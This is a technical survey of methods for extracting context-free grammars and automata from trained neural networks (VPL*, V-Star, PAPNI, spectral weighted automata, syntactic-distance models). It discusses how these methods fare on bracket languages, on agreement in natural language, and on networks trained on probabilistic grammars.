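Fifteen of the targets were the visibly pushdown languages from the original evaluation of VPL*. Exact acceptors for these languages apparently took the network's place. The two policies produced identical automata, with one to four states, and none of the 24,228 probes found a violation. This outcome was certain in advance because these languages contain only well-formed strings, so it checks the software but not how the method handles a network's mistakes. Little of the gated test involves the target,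 since about 79% of the 30,655 membership queries concerned class C trees, for which the gated policy returns "no" whatever the target does.

The next two targets were artificial acceptors built to break the rule. One accepts every string made up of round brackets and a neutral symbol. The other accepts the Dyck-1 strings, with or without one extra closing bracket in front. The last target was a trained transformer.

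| Target | Policy | States | Rules | Membership queries | Probes | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every string | Gated | 2 | 3 | 1,117 | 684 | 684 |
| Every string | Hybrid | 21 | 429 | 45,051 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Dyck-1, optional extra ) in front | Gated | 2 | 2 | 1,209 | 708 | 134 |
| Dyck-1, optional extra ) in front | Hybrid | 12 | 20 | 13,491 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| Transformer trained on Dyck-1 | Gated | 2 | 2 | 136 | 78 | 33 |
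| Transformer trained on Dyck-1 | Hybrid | 53 | 259 | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

For the target with the extra bracket, every witness had too many closing brackets and none had too many opening ones, so the witnesses indicated the actual fault.

Both artificial languages lie outside the class only because VPL* restricts the class to well-formed strings. Both are visibly pushdown under Alur and Madhusudan's broader definition, so a learner for the full class could in principle include the extra closing bracket in the grammar itself.

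### A transformer with a perfect test score

The transformer came from Molinolo De Ferrari's 2024 thesis, *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification*, supervised by Yovine and Mayr. Molinolo De Ferrari trained a two-layer model to tell balanced from unbalanced bracket strings of up to 16 symbols. Each symbol could attend to every symbol before and after it. The model classified the training, validation and test strings with 100% accuracy.

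Both policies recovered the Dyck-1 language from this model, but the model accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced probes in the gated run and 9,535 of the 12,001 in the hybrid run. Of those 9,535 probes, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones. Someone who saw only the test score and the grammar would conclude that the model had learned Dyck-1.

The grammar could hardly have shown anything else, because Dyck-1 is the language for which VPL* cannot distinguish a perfect model from one that accepts everything. The random trees in this experiment were also limited to depth 5, which allows at most four levels of nesting. Because the transformer was slow to run, da Silva and Yovine raised ε and δ to 0.05, so the check at i = 0 takes only 60 trees.

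They do not explain why the model accepts so many unbalanced strings. Some probes may have been longer than the strings it was trained on. Molinolo De Ferrari found that a similar model for Dyck-3, trained on strings of up to 96 symbols, dropped from 100% accuracy to 75% on a test set with strings of up to 128.

Another possible cause is that the model has no positional encoding, the component that normally gives a transformer the position of each symbol. Without it, attention to the whole string ignores order, so the model can't distinguish () from )( unless order affects the output in some other way. But a model that ignored order should not have scored 100%, because the unbalanced strings in the thesis were random sequences of brackets, and about a fifth of random 12-symbol sequences have six of each bracket. Either order does affect the output, or the test set contained few unbalanced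 strings with equal numbers of each bracket.

Da Silva and Yovine also tried a version of the model in which each symbol could attend only to earlier ones. In the thesis, its accuracy had stayed close to 50%. The model rejected every non-empty string in their sample, and both policies returned an automaton with one state. The extraction correctly reproduced the behavior of a network that had failed to learn the language, but this case could not distinguish the policies, so they left it out of the main results.

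### Why the share of witnesses is not an error rate

The same model accepted 42% of probes in the gated run and 79% in the hybrid run because the probes were chosen differently. Under the hybrid policy, each accepted string can add rows to the table, and the learner builds new trees from those rows. More of its queries therefore fall in regions where it has already found mistakes.

The counts are of trees, and several trees can yield the same string. If the network wrongly accepts aab, that one mistake can produce up to five witnesses. The 9,535 witnesses may therefore represent far fewer different strings.

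Da Silva and Yovine promise in their abstract to estimate how far a target deviates from the grammar class, but they acknowledge later in the paper that the detector does not do this. Such an estimate would require a separate sampler that draws class C trees from a fixed distribution, independently of the learner. If 1,060 such trees included no witness, for example, one could say with 99.5% confidence that the network accepts fewer than 0.5% of class C trees under that distribution, though the share could differ under another.

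### A larger automaton without a better grammar

For the transformer, the hybrid policy increased the automaton from 2 states to 53 and the grammar from 2 rules to 259. Most of the additional rules are duplicates or can never apply. Rules come only from transitions that join an opening bracket to its closing partner, so the grammar cannot express the automaton's information about unbalanced strings.

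On the three targets that accept unbalanced strings, the gated and hybrid grammars agreed on every well-formed string tested, but da Silva and Yovine have not proved that the grammars always agree. They compared the grammars on 2,000 random trees (200 for the transformer) and counted only those that encode well-formed strings, but they do not report how many did. Random trees rarely encode any but very short strings. Reducing the larger grammar to a readable size is also difficult, because a unique smallest automaton may not exist.

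The gated policy with the detector is therefore the better choice for a person who wants to read the grammar. On the transformer, it used 136 membership queries and 78 probes, returned two rules, and found 33 witnesses. The hybrid run needed 100 times as many membership queries, which is worthwhile mainly for collecting more examples of the network's mistakes.

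## When the nesting symbols are unknown or only examples are available

VPL* needs a user who knows which symbols open and close nested structures, and a network that answers queries. Other learners work when the nesting symbols are unknown or when only a file of strings is available, with or without labels, but each works only for certain languages.

### Why every learner needs a restriction

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that see the strings of a language one at a time and propose a grammar after each. A learner succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Clark and Eyraud (2007), in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, note that the context-free languages form such a class.

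This is because accepted strings alone never show which strings a language excludes. Suppose a learner could identify every finite set of strings of a's, as well as the infinite language a, aa, aaa and so on. We show it only a until it proposes the language {a}, then only aa until it proposes {a, aa}, and so on. The sequence contains every string of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its proposal, so it fails to identify that language.

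Rejected strings remove this obstacle, and a network can supply them because it can label any string. The remaining difficulty is computing time. Fisman and colleagues note that equivalence queries alone do not allow polynomial-time learning, even for regular languages. Adding membership queries solves the problem for regular languages. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Angluin and Kharitonov used an argument from cryptography to show that it does not solve the problem for context-free grammars.

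No polynomial-time algorithm can learn all context-free grammars from labelled examples and membership queries if, for example, RSA encryption is secure. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. If each message is a single bit, the encrypted strings that stand for 1 form a language. An attacker can produce labelled examples of this language by encrypting bits. Some systems are believed to stay secure even if the attacker can also have other strings decrypted, which amounts to making membership queries. Context-free grammars can encode the decryption functions of such systems, so an algorithm that learned these grammars could classify new encrypted strings and break the encryption. Equivalence queries do not help, because any class that is learnable from membership and equivalence queries is also predictable from membership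 queries and random labelled examples.

This result concerns the hardest grammars, and a small bracket grammar does not resemble an encryption system. But the result explains why practical learners either restrict the grammars they consider or require extra information, such as the roles of the symbols.

### Finding the brackets by repetition

Jia and Tan (2024), in *V-Star*, describe a tool that works out the opening and closing symbols for itself and then learns a visibly pushdown grammar. They built it to recover the input format of a program by running the program on test strings. V-Star starts from a few valid strings, called seed strings, and divides each into five parts, uxzyv, where x and y are not empty. The parts x and y form a *nesting pattern* if

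- repeating both of them k times gives a valid string for every k ≥ 1, and
- repeating them different numbers of times never does.

In Jia and Tan's example, the seed string is agcdcdhbcd. The pieces ag and hb enclose nested material, and cd may occur any number of times.

| Change to the seed string | Result | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat both ag and hb | agagcdcdhbhbcd | Yes |
| Repeat only ag | agagcdcdhbcd | No |
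| Repeat only hb | agcdcdhbhbcd | No |
| Repeat one cd | agcdcdcdhbcd | Yes |

So ag and hb form a nesting pattern, whereas cd can repeat by itself and needs no stack. V-Star then picks one symbol from each half of the pattern, preferring the outermost, so a becomes an opening symbol, b becomes a closing symbol, and g and h are treated as neutral. Choosing g and h as the brackets would have given the same language, so V-Star's choice of symbols has little significance.

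V-Star cannot test every number of repetitions k, so it starts with up to two and raises the limit only if no choice of symbols fits all the patterns it has found. It also tries every possible division of each seed string, which takes much less work when the strings are short. There are 495 ways to choose x and y in a string of ten symbols and 270,725 in a string of 50.

The method assumes that each opening symbol has only one possible matching closing symbol. Dyck languages meet this condition, but the second of Yellin and Weiss's test languages does not, because the symbol "a" can match either "c" or "d".

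Real formats also have brackets of several characters, such as the XML tags `<p>` and `</p>`, and symbols that are brackets only in some places. In the JSON text `{"{":true}`, the first `{` opens a structure, but the second is part of a name. V-Star tells them apart by checking whether the text stays valid when a symbol is repeated. Doubling the second `{` only makes the name longer, so V-Star does not treat it as a bracket. For brackets of several characters, V-Star looks for a fixed beginning and ending, learns what may stand between them with L*, and marks each bracket with an artificial symbol.

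Once V-Star has identified the brackets, it learns a visibly pushdown automaton using a table much like the one in L*, then converts the automaton into a grammar. Instead of using equivalence queries, it tests whether the automaton and the program agree on strings made by recombining beginnings, middles and endings of the seed strings.

Jia and Tan compared V-Star with two earlier tools, GLADE and Arvada, on five formats. The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of strings from the learned grammar that are valid) and recall (the share of valid strings that the grammar accepts), and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

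| Format | GLADE, F1 | Arvada, F1 | V-Star, F1 | V-Star queries | V-Star time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 541,000 | 33 minutes |
| XML | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 208,000 | 16 minutes |
| Lisp expressions | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16,000 | 77 seconds |
| While (a small programming language) | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1,440,000 | 1.5 hours |
| Mathematical expressions | 0.31 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4,738,000 | 6 hours |

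V-Star needed between 10 and 71 seed strings per format. Jia and Tan call the results exact learning, although they estimated both precision and recall from samples. They also acknowledge that the learned grammars tend to be larger and harder to read than the originals, partly because the learned grammars specify the form of every name and number and use automatically generated nonterminals. This is a serious drawback in an explanation, though it matters little for generating test inputs.

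### Replacing the parser with a network

Unlike a parser, a network does not follow its grammar at every depth. For example, a network might recognise Dyck-2 correctly up to depth 10 and reject everything deeper. Repeating the outermost brackets of a depth-10 seed string then gives a string of depth 11, which the network rejects, so V-Star misses the nesting pattern. The same test works on a seed string of depth 2. Seed strings for a network should therefore be shallow as well as short. The network must also accept them, and it may not accept every string in the intended language.

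Jia and Tan prove that some limit on the number of repetitions is always enough to find brackets that fit the seed strings, but their bound is of little use for a network. For a target automaton with m states it is

((m² + 2m)² + 1)²,

or 51,076 for three states. No trained network is likely to be reliable at that depth.

Wrongly accepted strings can make V-Star reject genuine nesting patterns, because it concludes that x and y do not form a pattern if the network accepts a string in which only x is repeated. Many genuine patterns could fail this test on a model like the transformer that da Silva and Yovine studied, which accepted many unbalanced strings. Such a failure would at least be a sign that something is wrong, whereas VPL* returned a clean grammar for the same transformer.

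After V-Star has chosen the brackets, however, it compares the automaton with the target only on balanced strings, so, like VPL*, it can miss disagreements on unbalanced ones. The test strings are also all made from pieces of the seed strings, so they are unlikely to reveal unusual mistakes such as the email network's acceptance of 25.net. It would be useful to add random strings or a search of the hidden states.

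### Learning from labelled strings

A learner that has only a fixed set of labelled strings cannot try out repetitions. PAPNI, which Muškardin and Burgstaller used to learn seven of 13 bracket languages perfectly, is designed for this case. It adds two preparatory steps to RPNI, a standard algorithm that learns a DFA from accepted and rejected strings.

RPNI first builds a tree with a branch for each string and a state at each node. It then merges states one pair at a time, as long as the resulting automaton is deterministic and still classifies every string in the sample correctly. Without the rejected strings, nothing would prevent a merge, and RPNI would end up with a single state that accepts everything.

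Like VPL*, PAPNI must know the role of each symbol in advance. It first discards all strings that are not well formed. Then it rewrites each closing symbol together with the opening symbol it removes from the stack. For Dyck-2 this gives, for example:

| Original string | Rewritten string | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `({})` | `(` `{` `}:{` `):(` | Accepted |
| `({)}` | `(` `{` `):{` `}:(` | Rejected |

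In the rewritten strings, each mismatch is a single symbol, either `):{` or `}:(`. A DFA with one accepting state and a reject state can therefore recognise Dyck-2 among the well-formed strings. RPNI learns this DFA, and PAPNI adds a stack to turn it into a pushdown automaton, which also rejects strings that are not well formed. A textbook construction can then convert the pushdown automaton into a grammar.

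Storing only the opening symbols on the stack appears to reduce the range of languages PAPNI can learn, although Muškardin and Burgstaller say it does not. For example, suppose a language requires a letter, a or b, before each opening bracket and the same letter after the matching closing bracket, so that a(b()b)a is correct and a(b()a)b is not. A visibly pushdown automaton can store each letter on the stack along with its bracket. PAPNI's stack holds only the bracket, so its states would have to encode the letters, and no finite number of states is enough because there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of letters at depth n.

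The rewriting also enlarges the alphabet from 2k symbols to k + k², where k is the number of kinds of bracket, so Dyck-4 needs 20 symbols instead of 8. The sample should ideally contain all of them.

To compare PAPNI with plain RPNI, Muškardin and Burgstaller generated 10,000 random strings of 4 to 50 symbols for each language and used half for learning and half for testing. PAPNI had the higher F1 score on all 13 languages and reached at least 0.8 on 12 of them, while RPNI's scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.98. In one case, RPNI built a DFA with 246 states and an F1 score of 0.60, whereas PAPNI's automaton had one state and made no errors. PAPNI's developers acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because no DFA can fully describe these languages.

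Some of the scores are based on very few accepted strings. PAPNI's worst score, 0.60, was for a language with ten accepted strings among about 5,000 in the learning set and nine in the test set. Random strings are rarely well formed, and PAPNI discards all malformed strings.

A network makes it easy to get a better sample. One can generate well-formed strings directly, swap some of their brackets to create mismatches, and use the network to label them all. Muškardin and Burgstaller suggest using PAPNI to analyse RNNs. The labels must come from the network, because a grammar learned from the original training labels describes the training data rather than the network. As with VPL*, it is also worth checking whether the network accepts any of the strings that PAPNI discards.

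### Learning from the contexts of substrings

Clark and Eyraud's learner needs only accepted strings and no information about brackets. It follows the linguist Zellig Harris's idea from the 1950s that expressions which can replace each other belong to the same category. The context of a substring is the text before and after it, and a language is *substitutable* if any two substrings that share one context share all their contexts. The learner groups substrings that share a context and makes each group a nonterminal. If a substring u consists of v followed by w, the learner adds a production that rewrites u's nonterminal as v's nonterminal followed by w's. For aⁿcbⁿ, the strings c and acb are enough, because they show that acb can stand wherever c can.

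The language aⁿbⁿ is not substitutable. In ab and aabb, a and aab both come before a final b, so the learner treats them as interchangeable. Replacing the first a of aabb with aab then gives aababb, which is not in the language. Dyck-1 is not substitutable either, because () and )( can both appear between ( and ), but only () is balanced by itself. The class of substitutable languages includes aⁿcbⁿ and palindromes with a marked centre, but a pattern rule set can't describe either of them.

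Learners of this type can handle more languages when they can make membership queries. *Using Contextual Representations to Efficiently Learn Context-Free Languages* (Clark, Eyraud and Habrard, 2010) gives a method that covers all regular languages and many context-free ones. Kanazawa's *Learning Context-Free Grammars from Positive Data and Membership Queries* describes learners that can define a nonterminal by several contexts at once. Consider the strings aᵐbⁿ in which either m is even and n = m, or m is odd and n = 2m. A string belongs to the even part if the language contains both the string itself and the string with aa added in front and bb at the end. Two membership queries can therefore test whether a string belongs to the even part, and a network's output could provide the answers.

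The network's mistakes are a greater problem here than not knowing which symbols nest. Yellin and Weiss object that learners of this kind, including Clark and Eyraud's, do not deal with noise. Suppose a network trained on aⁿcbⁿ also accepts acbb. Because of this one error, the learner treats b and bb as interchangeable, and its grammar allows any number of extra b's at the end.

### Choosing a method

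When the network is available, there is little reason to rely on a fixed sample, because the network can label new strings. The choice of method then depends mainly on whether the nesting symbols are known.

| Available information | Nesting symbols | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the network | Known | VPL* with a detector | The grammar covers only well-formed strings |
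| Queries and some accepted strings | Unknown | V-Star | Each opening symbol must have only one partner |
| Queries, preferably with hidden states | Unknown | Pattern rule sets | The DFAs must grow in a regular way |
| Accepted and rejected strings | Known | PAPNI | The sample needs well-formed strings of both kinds |
| Accepted and rejected strings | Unknown | RPNI | The result is only a finite automaton |
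| Accepted strings only | Unknown | Clark and Eyraud's learner | The language must be substitutable |

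## From bracket languages to natural language

English clauses can nest like brackets. In "The boys that the father watches know the farmers", the clause about the father sits inside the clause about the boys, which linguists call centre-embedding. Each subject must agree in number with its own verb, so "boys" takes "know" and "father" takes "watches". If { and } stand for a plural subject and a plural verb, ( and ) stand for a singular subject and a singular verb, and all other words are ignored, the sentence becomes {()}. The faulty version "The boys that the father watch knows the farmers" becomes {(}), which is not in Dyck-2.

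In principle, the nesting can continue without limit, but people can hardly follow "The boys that the father that the teachers like watches know the farmers", which corresponds to {({})}. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2007 corpus study by Fred Karlsson, who found that multiple centre-embedding is rare in writing and practically absent from speech. A network trained on ordinary text therefore gets almost no examples of deep nesting, and any rule for unlimited nesting extracted from it would be an extrapolation from one or two levels.

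Some dependencies cross instead of nesting. In the Swiss German for "that we helped Hans paint the house", the order is Hans, the house, helped, paint. "Helped" requires a dative object and "paint" an accusative one, so if round brackets stand for dative and curly brackets for accusative, the pattern is ({)}. In 1985 Stuart Shieber used such clauses to prove that Swiss German is not context-free. They can contain m dative nouns and n accusative nouns, followed by m verbs that take the dative and n that take the accusative, and no CFG can enforce both counts at once. An LSTM could do so with two counters, so a network might learn a pattern from Swiss German that every extracted CFG would get wrong.

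### What breaks the extraction methods

English has no symbols that always open or always close a structure. "Tree" is a subject that needs a verb in "the tree fell", but not in "the father under the tree watches". VPL* needs a fixed role for every symbol, so no assignment of roles to English words would work. V-Star can find the roles itself, but it assumes that each opening symbol has one possible partner, whereas a singular noun can go with any singular verb. Pattern rule sets fail because they do not allow two opening brackets at the same point to start with the same symbol, and "that the father" and "that the fathers" share their first two words.

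The vocabulary is also far too large for L*. Yellin and Weiss used at most ten symbols, while a typical language model of that period had a vocabulary of 50,000 words. L* tries every word after every state, so a table with 100 states and 100 endings would have about 500 million entries. Treating all words of a class, such as singular nouns, as one symbol would shrink the table, but choosing the classes already specifies part of the grammar.

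Ambiguity is a different problem, because the same string can have more than one parse. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) gives the example "the complex houses", which can be a noun phrase or a subject followed by its verb. Whether a network accepts or rejects a whole string does not show which reading it used, and the grammars that VPL* produces allow only one tree per string.

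Finally, a language model outputs probabilities, but L* needs a yes-or-no answer for each string. The threshold on next-symbol probabilities works for brackets because only a few symbols can come next. In text, thousands of words can come next, and a grammatical but odd word may get a tiny probability. A threshold low enough to accept it would probably also accept many errors. Researchers therefore usually compare two versions of a sentence and check which one the model assigns a higher probability, but L* can't use these comparisons directly.

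None of the methods described so far has produced a complete CFG from a network trained on ordinary text. Existing methods for such networks test single constructions or extract part of a grammar.

### Agreement over a distance

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained LSTMs to predict the next word of Wikipedia text in four languages, using about 90 million words for each. They took sentences in which at least three words separate two words that must agree in number, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the singular and plural forms of the second word, a test on which guessing would score 50%. So that the models couldn't rely on meaning, they also replaced the content words with random ones, which gave grammatical nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

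| Accuracy | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, real sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Five-word frequency counts, nonsense | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Number of real sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the real sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only slightly better than the LSTM. The LSTM's performance was surprising at the time because an influential 2016 study had concluded that training a network to predict words was not enough to teach it long-distance agreement.

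However, the agreeing pair was separated by only 3.6 to 4.5 words on average, and in Russian the LSTM limited to five words did almost as well as the full one. The English figures come from just 41 real sentences. More importantly, a single agreement only requires the network to remember whether a word is singular or plural, which a finite automaton can do.

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) traces this memory to two cells in an English LSTM, which carry the subject's number across the intervening words. Lakretz, Hupkes and their colleagues found a similar mechanism in 20 Italian LSTMs. When they switched off the two most important of the 1,300 units in each network, average accuracy fell to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Other units also recorded number, but only until the next noun or verb.

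### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

If the cells that carry number over a distance are already storing the outer subject's number, they can't also store the inner subject's. Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the Italian LSTM would fail when both dependencies were long, as in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". The network handled the outer verb well. When the two subjects differed in number, its accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance, because it usually gave that verb the number of the outer subject. It did much better when the inner subject and verb were adjacent, since the short-lived memory could then carry the inner subject's number.

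The same study tested 61 Italian students, who also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed slightly above chance. The comparison with the network is rough, because the students had to notice a wrong verb in a sentence shown word by word, while the researchers scored the network by which of two verb forms it gave a higher probability.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in English with an LSTM and four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. With short inner dependencies, the largest GPT-2 made almost no errors. Adding a three-word phrase, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", brought all the models below chance on the inner verb. This happened only when both the outer subject and the noun in the added phrase differed in number from the inner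 subject, so interference from the nearer noun probably contributed. These models are old, and their failures don't show what current language models can do.

In bracket terms, the Italian LSTM often continues `{(` with `}`. A CFG with correct nesting would describe Italian but not this mistake. A small finite automaton with one long-lasting and one short-lived memory would probably describe the network's agreement behaviour better.

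### Weighted automata from language models

A weighted finite automaton assigns each string a number, so it can approximate a language model without a threshold. *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2020) extracts one using only the probabilities that the network assigns to strings. The method starts from a Hankel matrix, a table similar to the observation table of L*. Each row corresponds to a prefix p, each column to a suffix s, and each entry is the probability f(ps) that the network assigns to the combined string.

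*Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) explains why this table is useful. Its rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding, and a weighted automaton can compute f exactly when the rank of the full, infinite table is finite. The rank is also the smallest possible number of states. In practice, the algorithm works on a finite part H of the table:

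1. Factor H approximately into P × S, where P has r columns and S has r rows. The number r becomes the number of states.
2. For each symbol σ, build a second table H_σ with entries f(pσs).
3. Compute the transition matrix A_σ = P⁺ H_σ S⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.
4. Take the initial weights from the row of P for the empty beginning, and the final weights from the column of S for the empty ending.

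A nested language shows the limit. Suppose a network gives aⁿbⁿ the probability 1/2ⁿ and every other string 0. The part of the table with a's as beginnings and b's as endings is

| | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| aaa | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

and so on. No row is a combination of the others, so the rank is infinite. The best approximation of rank r to this part keeps the r largest entries, which belong to the r shallowest strings, and drops all deeper ones. This fits the depth limit that Okudono and colleagues found for weighted parentheses.

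Eyraud and Ayache tested their method on 62 synthetic and real data sets and found that the automata approximated the networks well. But the automata need a matrix for each word, so one with 100 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would contain 500 million numbers, compared with about 70 million weights in the Italian LSTM. Such an automaton might run faster than the network, but it would be too large for anyone to read.

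Other methods build the automaton from the network's hidden states, but sparse transitions leave gaps in it. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) identify a second obstacle in natural-language tasks: the automaton loses information about a word's context. They adjust the transition matrices to preserve more of that context. On two natural-language data sets, Wei and colleagues (2022) obtained automata that matched the networks more precisely than those from earlier methods. Such automata describe how the network's output changes from word to word, but they do not represent phrases or clauses.

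### Trees from a network's internal values

Some recurrent language models are designed so that one can read a phrase structure from their internal values. Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017) introduced the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN) in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*. It computes a *syntactic distance* for each pair of neighbouring words, which should be large at the boundary between two large phrases. To build a tree, one splits the sentence at the largest distance and then splits each part in the same way. If the distances in "the keys are red" are 1, 3 and 2, the first split gives "the keys" and "are red". *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling* (2020) points out that N − 1 distances are enough to specify a binary tree over N words.

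PRPN learns these distances without seeing any trees, because they control which earlier words it can use for its predictions. At word t, the gate for an earlier word i is

gᵢ = αᵢ₊₁ × αᵢ₊₂ × … × αₜ₋₁,

where αⱼ is close to 1 if the distance dₜ before word t is clearly larger than the distance dⱼ before word j, and close to 0 if it is clearly smaller. A word that starts a larger phrase than word t therefore closes the gates for everything before it. Training the network to predict words adjusts the distances as well.

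*Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) obtained trees from a modified LSTM, the ON-LSTM. Its units have a fixed order, and an additional forget gate takes values that rise from 0 to 1 along that order. The gate erases the units at the start and keeps those at the end, so values of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 would erase the first three units. As a result, the early units hold short-lived information and the later ones hold information about larger phrases. The gate erases more units when a larger phrase has just ended, so the number of erased units can serve as a syntactic distance.

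The usual test compares these trees with trees drawn by linguists for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The F1 score here measures how well the phrases in the two sets of trees agree. Shen, Tan and their colleagues give these averages:

| Source of the trees | F1 |
|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 20.0 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 47.7 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 36.6 |
| PRPN | 37.4 |
| Always splitting off the first word | 39.8 |
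| Random trees | 18.4 |

Only layer 2 beats the simple rule of always splitting off the first word, and the researchers needed the linguists' trees to identify it as the best layer. They would not know which layer to use for a language without such trees.

The PRPN figure comes from *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, a critical replication by Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018). They found that the original experiments had tuned and even trained the parser on what was effectively the test set. When they repeated the experiments with separate training and test data, the main result held up. PRPN found noun phrases fairly well, but many of its smallest groupings looked random, such as "The entire Minoan" in "The entire Minoan civilization".

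The strength of the result depends on the baseline. Htut and colleagues list a score of 16.5 for always splitting off the first word, far below PRPN's 37.4, but the later ON-LSTM paper lists 39.8 for the same rule. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) notes that evaluation methods vary widely between papers. Under one shared evaluation, it reports 49.0 for a tuned PRPN and 49.4 for the ON-LSTM, so much of the newer design's apparent advantage may come from tuning.

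These trees show which words the network groups together, but they have no labels such as "noun phrase" and no productions. The splitting procedure gives a tree to any sequence of words, even an ungrammatical one, so it can't be used to test whether a sequence belongs to the language. The procedure also needs a network built for the purpose, so it doesn't explain an ordinary LSTM.

One can learn an actual grammar directly from text. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) does this for English and Chinese, and the resulting trees agree with linguists' trees better than those from PRPN or the ON-LSTM. But that grammar models the text and doesn't explain another network trained on it.

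### Networks trained on probabilistic grammars

Between brackets and real text are languages generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), in which every production has a probability. The experimenters know the correct grammar and can make it resemble natural language in chosen ways. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, used a small PCFG for centre-embedded sentences. Its core is

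S → N V | N S V,

where each noun N agrees in number with its verb V, and any number of adjectives can come before either. One probability controls the depth of the sentences and another controls the number of adjectives, so the researchers could vary depth and length separately.

They trained six kinds of RNN, including two with a built-in stack, on samples of a million words. All of them handled longer gaps between subject and verb than they had seen in training, but none generalised systematically to deeper nesting. On these more deeply nested sentences, an LSTM often got the innermost verbs right, and sometimes the outermost one, but failed on those in between. Bernardy had seen the same pattern with brackets.

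This language would be a good next test for extraction. Its nouns always open a dependency, its verbs always close one, and its adjectives are neutral, so VPL* could learn it. It also has a vocabulary of only about 25 words. The learner would have to infer from the network that nouns and verbs must agree and that a new noun can't follow a verb.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart made their PCFGs ambiguous. Each grammar has L levels of v symbols, and every symbol expands into two or three symbols of the next level. No two symbols share an expansion, but a group of three words might come from one three-part rule or from a two-part rule and a neighbouring word. Given a sentence, the network must identify the symbol at the top of the sentence's tree.

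The researchers designed an algorithm that recovers the rules from such labelled sentences. It measures how strongly each pair or triple of neighbouring words correlates with the label. Groups that expand the same symbol have similar correlations, so the algorithm clusters them, replaces each group with its symbol, and repeats the process one level up. The theory predicts that the number of training sentences needed is roughly proportional to

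v m₃ m₂ᴸ⁻¹,

where m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part rules per symbol. In one setting with three levels, this grows as v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary requires 32 times as many sentences. Convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows, followed this prediction closely in the settings tested, and transformers did so in a simpler setting.

This suggests that the networks learn in a similar way to the algorithm, but Parley and colleagues did not test RNNs or extract a grammar from any trained network. Their grammars also have no recursion. Every tree has exactly L levels, so sentences have at most 3ᴸ words and the language is finite.

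In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) studied how language models learn the parts of a PCFG, called subgrammars. They proved that a model's loss on the whole grammar is a linear combination of its losses on the top-level subgrammars, so in principle one can measure how well the model has learned each of them. In their experiments, models learned the subgrammars in parallel, whereas children master simple structures first. If training were stopped early so that extraction could begin with a simple subgrammar, the network would therefore probably not have fully learned that subgrammar.

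## Judging whether the grammar explains the network

An extracted grammar can describe the language a network has learned or reconstruct the language it was meant to learn. Research on extraction often mixes these two aims. Yellin and Weiss want the grammar to help people understand the network and verify its correctness, but also to generalise the network's rules to strings on which it fails. A grammar can match both languages exactly only if the network has learned its intended language perfectly.

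Their experiment compared each grammar with the intended one and not with the network, so it measured only how well the method reconstructs the intended grammar. If a method can recover the right grammar from a network that generalises badly, that grammar may describe the network poorly. The grammar also can't verify that the network is correct, because the method may smooth out the network's mistakes.

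### Can an unlimited grammar describe a limited network?

A network with fixed precision can track Dyck-2 only to a limited nesting depth, but the grammar for Dyck-2 allows any depth, so the two must disagree on infinitely many strings. If they disagreed on only finitely many, correcting the network's equivalent DFA on those strings would produce a DFA for Dyck-2, which is impossible.

The usual reply is that the grammar expresses the rule that the network approximates. Saying that a pocket calculator adds numbers explains it better than a table of every sum it gets right, even though it fails when the numbers have too many digits. Linguists likewise use grammars to model what speakers know, although speakers struggle to follow sentences with more than a few levels of centre-embedding.

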